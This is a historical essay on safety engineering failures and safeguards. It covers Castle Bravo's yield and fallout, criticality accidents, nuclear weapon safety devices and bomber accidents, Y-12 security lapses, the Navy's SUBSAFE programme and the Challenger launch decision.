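In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, Los Alamos tried out a hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and the actual yield as 15. Fallout reached inhabited atolls more than 100 miles away and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

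The usual explanation for Bravo's yield is that the designers wrongly treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, as inert. The rest was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very readily. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, energetic neutrons also produced tritium by splitting lithium-7, which greatly increased the yield. Ord and his colleagues use Bravo as their main example of a model that failed because it left something out.

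The story is probably wrong, though it is plausible. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. The best available figure for its tritium production rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, examined modern simulations of the explosion, they found that lithium-7 had not contributed very much. They asked the rival weapons laboratory at Livermore to check, and its codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but say that the real reason may never be known. Their article does not publish the simulation results in detail, so outsiders have to take the conclusion partly on trust. Still, agreement between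 two laboratories using separate codes is much better evidence than a story that Los Alamos documents and popular histories had repeated for decades.

The yield was also less of a surprise than is often claimed. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that the test's scientific staff had asked the designers for the largest yield they thought possible. The rule was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the maximum. In December, while still pressing the designers for an official figure, William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, ordered that safety measures for people assume a yield larger than 15 megatons. The designers' answer, about 15 megatons, arrived by radio on 18 February. Kunkle and Ristvet think Ogle's order may have prevented immediate deaths.

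The islanders were harmed by an assumption about fallout that planners had drawn from an earlier 10-megaton test, called Mike, in November 1952. The planners had been very cautious before Mike. They consulted oceanographers about whether the blast could set off an undersea landslide and a tsunami, studied whether its dust might cool the Earth, and moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. None of the feared disasters happened, and monitoring teams could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris. The planners supposed that the rest had risen into the stratosphere and would stay there until it was too dispersed and weak to hurt anyone.

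The planners therefore counted only the debris below the stratosphere for Bravo, though they expected the cloud to rise almost 100,000 feet and the stratosphere began at about 60,000. They were careful within that model, allowing for 12 hours of significant fallout where experience suggested 6, including particles down to 70 micrometres across where earlier studies had stopped at 100, and widening the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But these margins could not make up for leaving out the upper part of the cloud. Its debris came down within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The planners also had orders to avoid evacuating islanders if they could, partly because budgets were tight and partly because the fears about Mike now looked unrealistic.

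Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because the cloud would have been nearly as large. A 7-megaton test later in the series supports their argument, since its cloud reached 94,000 feet. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for the defence agency, so both had some reason to defend the institutions involved. They do clear the bomb's designers of much of the blame, but they are hard on the people who planned for the fallout.

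### Uranium in water

A decade before Bikini, workers at Oak Ridge were in danger from something that physicists in the Manhattan Project already understood, whereas nobody at Bikini knew how the stratospheric debris would behave. The Oak Ridge plants separated uranium-235, the form that bombs need, from ordinary uranium. If enough uranium-235 collects in one place, a chain reaction starts and can kill everyone nearby with radiation, even without a nuclear explosion. The amount needed depends on the surroundings. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal needs about 50 kilograms, but less than one kilogram can be enough if the uranium is dissolved in water, which slows the neutrons and makes them far more likely to split nuclei.

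Richard Feynman's lecture *Los Alamos from Below* describes a visit to Oak Ridge by Emilio Segrè, a senior colleague of his when he was a young physicist at Los Alamos. Segrè saw men wheeling around a tank of uranium solution, and they intended to handle the enriched material the same way. The Army had not told the plant's workers what the uranium was for. Some of the officers in charge knew roughly how much a bomb needed, and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much at once. They did not know that a chain reaction can start with much less uranium when it is dissolved in water.

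Los Alamos worked out safe quantities and sent Feynman to explain them. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood how the danger arose. The officer in charge thought it over for a few minutes and agreed. Once the plant's engineers understood the danger, they could look for hazards that no list of rules from Los Alamos would have covered, and they redesigned parts of the process. Feynman, a famous storyteller, gave this account some thirty years later, so he may have polished the dialogue.

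Expertise alone did not prevent fatal accidents at Los Alamos. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was working late, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core to measure how close it came to a chain reaction as the bricks reflected neutrons back into it. His instruments showed that adding the next brick would set off a chain reaction. As he pulled the brick away he dropped it onto the core, and he died of radiation sickness 25 days later. New rules required at least two people at such experiments. Seven others were in the room on 21 May 1946 when Louis Slotin lowered a beryllium shell over the same core, holding up one edge with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later.

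The two-person rule addressed the fact that Daghlian had been almost alone, but the experiment still depended on a steady hand. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved the operators to a control room about a quarter of a mile from the core. This is closer to what Yudkowsky calls deep security, because a slip would no longer kill anyone. Keeping finished weapons from exploding by accident was a separate problem, and Los Alamos and others developed rules for it over the following decades.

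### Spies inside the fence

The secrecy that endangered Oak Ridge came from a policy called compartmentalisation, under which Groves wanted each person to know only what the job required. The policy was meant to ensure that a spy or a careless talker could give away only one piece of the project, and to keep people's minds on their own work. This was practical for the tens of thousands of workers at the production plants, because operating a uranium separator does not require knowing how a bomb works.

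Designing the bomb at Los Alamos meant combining nuclear physics, explosives and metallurgy, so Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss the whole problem at regular meetings. The main defence against spies was to check people before they joined, and Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed. Fuchs, a German-born physicist and a communist, came with the British mission, and Groves accepted the British clearance. He worked in the theoretical division under Bethe, who thought highly of him, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Hall, a Harvard graduate, was 19 when he approached the Soviets on his own initiative in 1944. Both men worked on implosion, the method of squeezing the plutonium core with explosives, so their jobs required them to know much of what they passed on.

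Compartmentalisation limits how much each person can betray, but someone whose job is to put the pieces together can still betray a great deal. Stricter rules at Los Alamos would have reduced what Fuchs and Hall could learn, but they would also have slowed the design and left fewer people able to find its mistakes. Better vetting looks like the less disruptive remedy, at least for Fuchs, whose communist past was discoverable. The Soviet Union had at least one other spy at Los Alamos and could compare its spies' reports to guard against deception. It tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949.

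American codebreakers, not the project's security officers, eventually exposed both men. Soviet clerks enciphered their telegrams with pages of random figures meant to be used only once, but the office that printed the pages had issued some twice. Codebreakers could subtract one message from another enciphered with the same page, much as the Germans had done with Naval Cypher No. 3. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, and using the telegrams in court would have revealed that the Americans could read them.

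## Preventing accidental and unauthorised nuclear explosions, 1950s to 2012

A nuclear weapon must explode whenever the president orders it to, and never at any other time. Weapons engineers call this the always/never problem. These requirements conflict because any switch that keeps a stray current from firing the weapon can also fail to close in wartime. The armed forces wanted weapons that worked at short notice, so "always" had powerful backers from the start, while "never" gained advocates more slowly.

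In many early bombs the nuclear material sat in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted only before an attack. Until then, a crash could set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States began to deploy bombs with the nuclear material sealed inside, and it kept many of them on aircraft that could take off within minutes. Safety now depended much more on the bomb's electrical parts, which were the responsibility of Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes Sandia's safety work in detail. William Stevens ran the laboratory's nuclear safety department from 1968, and his history is candid about the people who obstructed the work, but it gives only one side of several long disputes.

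### Locks for weapons on allied bases

A 1957 Sandia report tried to decide how many accidental nuclear explosions the United States could accept. According to Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the limit was set so that expected American deaths per year would be comparable to those from hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Iklé's 1958 study for the RAND Corporation, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, considered deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons and making more use of sensors that would block firing until the weapon had experienced the conditions of real use.

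Sandia began fitting such sensors to warheads bound for Europe in 1959. One was a switch that closed only after the sustained acceleration of a missile launch. Sandia called the devices "goofproofers", and the name did not help Sandia promote them. Someone bluntly told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. Sandia's own design groups also resented being ordered to install the devices.

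Sensors that detect a weapon's flight did not work for demolition charges, because soldiers leave these in place. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that responded to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In 1960, colleagues described it to Harold Agnew of Los Alamos. That December, Agnew travelled with members of a congressional committee worried about who really controlled American weapons on allied bases, and he saw that the switch could help.

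The permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a weapon's arming circuit open until someone enters the right number. Early versions used four digits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and some official studies concluded that guards were enough. The armed services even had the name changed from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link".

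President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In June 1962 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's memo *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for long-range missiles until a feasibility study was ready.

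The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) says a permissive action link (PAL) is meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or coerced American troops, and allies. He notes that allies were the original reason for PALs. His list is in effect a threat model, and it does not include fires or crashes. Sandia kept PALs separate from safety devices because a crew should unlock the PAL soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready, while the safety switches should stay open until the last practical moment.

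### One in a million and one in a billion

An implosion bomb detonates its explosive at many points at once to squeeze the plutonium evenly. A bullet or a crash is more likely to set off the explosive at one point, which pushes the plutonium to one side. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. The conventional explosive still goes off and can scatter plutonium over a wide area.

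The rule applies to the worst point because of an argument in the 1960s. According to Stevens, designers had found that detonation at one particular point had about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a yield. If the chance of an accident starting at that point was also one in 1,000, the combined chance was one in a million, and the weapon seemed to pass. But nobody had good evidence for how likely an accident was to start there. In April 1968 the Pentagon sent the laboratories a definition that required the chance of a yield to be no more than one in a million for detonation at any single point.

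Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the weapons laboratories, worried that requirements typically allowed a one-in-a-million chance that faulty parts would set off a warhead, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it meant per weapon, 10,000 weapons carried a combined risk of about one in 100, which no politician could have defended.

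The Walske criteria of March 1968 limited the chance of a premature nuclear explosion before launch. In normal conditions, which a weapon should survive in working order, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. For 10,000 weapons, the first limit gives a combined lifetime risk of one in 100,000. Both limits assume that nobody sends the weapon an arming signal, so they don't cover sabotage or unauthorised use. Walske wrote that he did not expect the criteria to add to the time or cost of development.

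Experiments cannot confirm failure rates this low. If a device never fails in n trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Confirming the limit of one nuclear explosion per million accidents would therefore take about three million crashes without an explosion. Engineers can instead estimate the failure rate of each safeguard and multiply the results. If two safeguards each fail in one accident out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one accident out of a million. The failures may not be independent, however, because a fire hot enough to defeat one safeguard may well defeat the other.

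Defence contractors nevertheless used such methods to produce probabilities of one in ten billion or less, with no accident records to support them. Sandia tried to do better by having a computer trace every way an electrical system could malfunction. The test case was the wiring of an imaginary kitchen stove, chosen to avoid secrecy rules, and even that had too many failure paths to check. Stevens told his staff to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave in a fire or a crash, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong, rather than rely on probabilities at all.

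### Three bomber accidents

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One fell freely and broke apart, and part of it, containing uranium, is still in the ground because a 50-foot excavation failed to reach it. The other came down by parachute with little damage, and on the way down it went through most of the steps of a real attack. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe.

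Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better to such an accident. The modification kits were in the supply pipeline, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the accident, the Air Force took that type of bomb off deployment until the modifications were finished. Stevens, who could not discuss the classified details, knew of no procedure for checking whether units installed safety changes on time.

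In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling aircraft above Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs detonated on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium. The Americans removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and searched until April for a bomb that had fallen into the sea. Two years later another B-52 crashed and burned on the ice near Thule, Greenland. The explosive in all four bombs detonated, contaminating the ice, and the Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert.

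None of these six detonations produced a nuclear explosion. That is reassuring about one-point safety, but six detonations are far too few to confirm a probability as low as one in a million. Even if the chance of a nuclear yield had been one in ten each time, there would have been a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six produced one.

A less famous incident is better evidence about the wiring. In 1962 ground crews unloaded four bombs from an aircraft that had been on alert overseas and found their safety switches in the armed position. Paul Souder of Sandia spent seven months finding the cause. A loose nut in a junction box had connected an arming line to a radar-heating circuit that no longer served any purpose. The Pentagon did not classify the incident as an accident.

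Fire was just as unpredictable. From 1969 to 1972 Sandia heated the plastics that surround electronic parts and found that every circuit-board filling it tested could char and conduct electricity. Current could then flow between wires that were separate in the circuit diagram. One new weapon entering production had this problem, so Sandia had the few finished units recalled and added fuses.

### Strong links, weak links and a unique signal

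Sandia's engineers stopped asking how a whole weapon would behave in a fire. They looked for a few parts whose behaviour they could predict, and arranged them so that the rest of the weapon mattered much less. The design works as follows:

1. An exclusion region, which is a barrier around the detonation system, keeps electrical energy out. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) calls this the first line of defence against accidents.
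2. Power can enter only through strong links, which are switches built to stay open in severe heat, crushing and shock. A modern weapon has two independent safety systems of this kind. One needs a signal that a person intends to use the weapon, and the other needs a signal that the weapon is on its proper flight path.
3. Inside the region are weak links, parts that the weapon cannot fire without and that fail early and permanently. An example is a capacitor that stops holding a charge when it gets hot. The weak links sit near the strong links so that the same fire reaches both, and they should fail well before a strong link or the barrier gives way.
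4. A strong link closes only when it receives its own unique signal, a pattern that stray electricity is very unlikely to produce.

The unique signal is a sequence of 24 events, each either type A or type B. Steel teeth in the strong link typically encode the correct order. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one place, and a single wrong one locks it in the safe position. If an accident produced A and B events like tosses of a fair coin, the chance of matching the whole sequence would be (1/2)²⁴, or one in 16,777,216.

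However, Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992) point out in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* that accidents do not generate As and Bs like tosses of a fair coin. If the pattern were 23 As followed by a B, and damaged wiring happened to produce A 23 times out of 24, the chance of a match would be (23/24)²³ × (1/24), or about one in 64. A pattern that alternated between A and B would be worse, because a loose live wire swinging between two contacts could produce it every time.

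Real patterns therefore contain twelve events of each type, so if events are independent, a fair coin is the source most likely to produce the pattern by accident. The four possible pairs (AA, AB, BA and BB) also appear about equally often, in case each event influences the next. For one such pattern, Mueller and colleagues' formula for this kind of influence gives a worst-case probability of about one in eight million. They also exclude runs of more than four and repeating or symmetrical patterns. They did not treat the calculated figure as the true probability, and chose a length that left a margin for weaknesses they had not noticed. Some strong links can reset themselves and accept another attempt, so they need longer patterns. One used 47 events, and its engineers planned for a fault that generated attempts as fast as possible for 30 days.

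The wiring between the cockpit and the bomb must not store the pattern, and it must carry only one event at a time. Mueller and colleagues compare it to a telephone system that receives a message one piece per call, and so can never lose, copy or rearrange the whole message. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* models how links between events make an accidental match more likely, and also recommends sending the events separately. Engineers who follow these rules don't have to analyse how every wire and computer in the aircraft would behave in a crash.

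Working from a list of accident scenarios could not have achieved this, because an engineer can block only the listed paths for stray current and has to assume that no others exist. It is hard to imagine anyone listing a loose nut and a disused radar heater in advance. A unique signal provides what Yudkowsky calls deep security, because current may reach the strong link by any path as long as it does not arrive in the right order.

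The design still assumes that the barrier will last until the weak links fail, and that the two safety systems will not fail for the same reason. The Department of Defense manual *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996) acknowledged that nobody had tested combinations of abnormal conditions extensively. The pattern is also usually unclassified. This does not matter in a fire, but an intruder could look the pattern up, so the weapon also needs secret PAL codes.

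Users could also bypass the design. The first bomb with most of the new safety features, a version of the B61, reached production in late 1977. The ageing F-4 fighter could not send it the unique signal in flight, so the Air Force had asked for an override switch on the bomb's casing. It proposed to use the override while loaded aircraft stood on the ground, which would disable one of the two safety systems throughout the alert. Sandia objected that F-4s had recently suffered several stray-voltage faults, one of which had operated a safety component in a bomb. A review at an air base in West Germany recommended approving the Air Force's rules anyway.

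### Peurifoy's campaign and the Drell panel

Sandia designed the safeguards in a few years, but repairing or retiring older weapons took much longer. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, had complained in a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more staff worked on making weapons reliable than on making them safe. Managers recalled the memo and kept a single copy on file, but the debate it started helped bring about Stevens's department.

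Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk and that several older types needed the new safety system. Two of Sandia's vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, opposed him. They argued that refitting old bombs would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace them, and that the money was better spent on research.

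Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, took his side. In November 1974 Fowler wrote to the government recommending that it retire, refit or replace eleven types of weapon. Until then, he wrote, aircraft should carry them on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". The government responded with lengthy studies. Stan Spray, who led the safety system's design, briefed visitors using charred circuit boards and crushed parts, which angered two senior officials. By 1990 about 5,000 people had attended his briefing.

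The resistance was partly practical. Refits competed with new weapons for money and factory time, and crews had to be able to fire on short notice. Pentagon officers also changed jobs every few years, while Sandia's engineers stayed. In 1979 the Defense Department endorsed a safer stockpile in principle, but accepted only two of the proposed refits.

By the late 1980s the argument centred on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on ground alert. In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, invited the senior council on nuclear weapons to a briefing and got no reply. That year a review led by Gordon Moe, a consultant, warned that the risk of an accident would remain unacceptably high until officials dealt with the old weapons. Sandia's president softened a letter of protest and sent it to a lower-ranking official, who did not answer either. In April 1989 Senator John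 Glenn happened to visit Sandia, heard Peurifoy's briefing and promised to raise the matter with the new energy secretary.

In spring 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories, including Narath, who had become Sandia's president, told Congress they were concerned about the SRAM-A missile. The *Washington Post* reported in May that the Pentagon had decided to keep it on alert. In June the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the missile off the bombers, at first temporarily, and the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists to examine weapon safety. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, and John Foster and Charles Townes were its other members.

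The Drell panel reported in December 1990, soon after Cheney had made his order permanent. It found, partly through better computer models, that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than designers had believed. It also called for a joint policy on repairing or retiring old weapons, which the defense and energy secretaries signed in 1991. Stevens dismisses the idea that the laboratory directors forced the decision, and gives more credit to Peurifoy, Moe and luck. Stevens was Peurifoy's colleague, but the dates support his complaint about delay, since the SRAM-A left alert almost sixteen years after Fowler's letter.

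The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a critique of spending at the weapons laboratories, argues that later safety upgrades bought several orders of magnitude less safety per dollar than other federal programmes. It notes that nuclear weapons accidents have few if any known victims. This objection is reasonable for the 1990s, when the most worrying weapons were gone, but it would be a weak one to Peurifoy's campaign, because the absence of a nuclear explosion is little evidence of how close the Goldsboro accident came to causing one.

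### Guards, mock attackers and intruders

Human attackers call for different defences. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule does not help if the two conspire. In 1961 Stevens noticed another weakness. Sandia's own manuals and courses gave military technicians extremely detailed descriptions of the weapons' circuits. From 1961 until at least 1981, Sandia employed specialists in "adversary simulation", who studied how someone might defeat its locks.

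The Department of Energy tests the guards at its nuclear plants with mock assaults, in which a red team plays terrorists. These tests work only if the guards don't know the attack plans in advance. In June 2003 the guards did suspiciously well in a test at Y-12, the wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge that now stores much of the country's bomb-grade uranium. The department's inspector general found that two of them had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand. Other guards told the inspector general that cheating of various kinds went back to the 1980s.

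Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, cut through Y-12's fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with human blood and struck it with a hammer. The inspector general's report that August described "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms. Sensors detected the intruders, but guards were used to false alarms and were slow to investigate. A camera that should have shown the breach had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. Managers had let repairs pile up and relied on patrols to make up for the broken equipment. Federal officials at the site knew about the backlog but believed they were not supposed to interfere with the contractors.

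## Submarine safety and the Space Shuttle, 1963 to 2003

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and each accident killed a crew of seven. In all three cases the danger came from nature, with no enemy involved.

Engineers whose systems face natural hazards but no attackers still need to distrust their assumptions and demand evidence that a system is safe before they use it. Because nobody is searching for flaws to exploit, a good safety record is stronger evidence than it would be against an attacker, as long as conditions stay the same. It is much weaker evidence about conditions the system has never met. A rare flaw can still be fatal. At depth, the sea presses on every pipe joint of a submarine at once, so one bad joint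 among thousands may be enough to sink it.

### Thresher and SUBSAFE

Nobody knows exactly why Thresher sank. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard. If the other joints were substandard at the same rate, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

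The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked them. The shipyard had found good evidence of faulty joints before Thresher sailed, but apparently no one was required to act on it.

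Less than two months later, the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring the submarine back up if water gets in. Other offices deal with fires, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE's staff do not consider whether a submarine can carry out its mission.

Within that scope, the Navy certifies a submarine only on objective quality evidence, meaning records such as weld forms, test results and the signatures of the people who did the work. Sullivan told Congress that without such records there is no basis for certification, "no matter who did the work or how well ...". The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine, and anyone who later opens a certified system has to document that they restored it.

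Three separate offices must agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and meeting the safety rules. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The safety and quality office audits the work. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two in the room, and any of them can stop the process until a problem is resolved. Auditors check a sample of each submarine's records and equipment, and inspect the shipyards, the engineering offices and the Navy's headquarters. In yearly training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

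Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the next forty years, up to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE certified. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen, and the probability of losing no more than one would have been about one in 40,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

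It is harder to show that SUBSAFE was the reason for this record. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the programme "wildly successful" because of it. But the earlier period goes back to 1915, and later submarines were better in many ways. Sullivan also said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion. If so, losses of that kind have also stopped, for reasons other than SUBSAFE. A better test would compare flooding accidents in certified and uncertified submarines of the same age, but Sullivan gave no such figures.

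The programme also weakened over time. In the mid-1980s, audits found discrepancies in certified systems, and several components failed. A senior review group, which worked with more urgency after the Challenger accident, reported an unacceptable level of complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality office to strengthen its checks only in September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began.

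### The night before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped to lift the Shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the trouble with the joints to a pressure test in 1977. The metal parts of a joint bent apart instead of together, opening a gap that could keep the rings from sealing. Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, objected to the design, but Thiokol did not think the gap would cause serious problems.

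An O-ring partly eroded on the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. In December 1982 Marshall stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, but flights continued. After worse damage in 1985, NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters, a formal warning about a problem serious enough to justify stopping a launch. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for six launches in a row.

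On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight and was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. No Shuttle had flown below 53°F (12°C), and on that flight a large amount of hot gas had leaked past an O-ring. The engineers worried that cold rubber would spring back too slowly to seal the joint as it opened. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that he opposed the launch because of what he had seen when he inspected the hardware from the 53°F flight.

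In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes a weak point in their case. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the data were inconclusive but things were "going in the wrong direction". NASA did not accept the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a break, during which its senior managers reversed the recommendation without their engineers' agreement. The temperature had risen to 36°F by liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later.

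The discussion that night centred on flights with damaged O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later plotted the flight history in two ways. The first plot shows only the flights with damage, which are spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The second adds the flights without damage, which provide most of the evidence that warmth protected the rings. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been less than 0.5 per cent.

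The statistician Edward Tufte has suggested that a full display of the data might have changed the decision. This is plausible, but nobody should have needed that display to justify waiting. The forecast was 27 degrees colder than any previous launch and, as Thiokol engineer Robert Ebeling recalled, "way below what we qualified for". If NASA had asked Thiokol to show that the joint would work at 26°F, the gaps in the data would have been a reason not to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) quotes the commission's finding that NASA instead required the contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch".

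*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, records that Stanley Reinartz, the Shuttle projects manager at Marshall, decided not to pass the engineers' concern up to the next level, so the most senior managers never heard the argument. They also did not know about the launch constraint or the six waivers. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known all the facts.

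### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put the chance at around one in 100. Managers put it at one in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

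The history of solid-fuel rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that great care might bring it below one in 100. NASA officials replied that these were unmanned rockets and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

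Engineers disagreed about how likely the Shuttle's main engines were to fail. Those at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance at one in 10,000, while NASA's engineers at Marshall put it much higher, at one in 300. An independent consultant guessed one or two in 100. NASA's managers again said one in 100,000.

The Shuttle's later record provides a rough check on these estimates. Through Columbia's last flight in 2003, NASA had launched 113 Shuttle missions and lost two. At a risk of one loss in 100 flights, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 31%. At the managers' figure of one in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

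Feynman also found a false safety margin. On one flight, gas had burned a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its beams were not supposed to crack at all. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice as large as its predictions.

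He found similar reasoning about the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had first found a crack. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, which let them treat cracks as a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem.

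### How the damage became normal

The commission portrayed managers who had broken rules to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls starting from the same assumption, since she was looking for a case of misconduct to study. She picked the three most controversial rule violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules. She then worked through the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards, using the commission's archive of more than 122,000 pages, and found a sequence that kept repeating:

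1. Engineers examined the boosters after a flight and found damage that the design did not allow for. They treated it as a sign of possible danger.
2. NASA formally recorded the problem.
3. Engineers analysed the damage, and sometimes made a repair.
4. Engineers and managers agreed that the remaining risk was acceptable, and put this in writing.
5. The Shuttle flew again and came back safely. The damage they had just accepted became the standard for judging the next case.

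Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable because the engineers compared the new damage with what they had accepted last time, rather than with the original design, which allowed none. The evidence was also confusing, because several flights without damage might follow a damaged one and make a repair look successful. Once damage became common, it seemed to be part of how the boosters worked.

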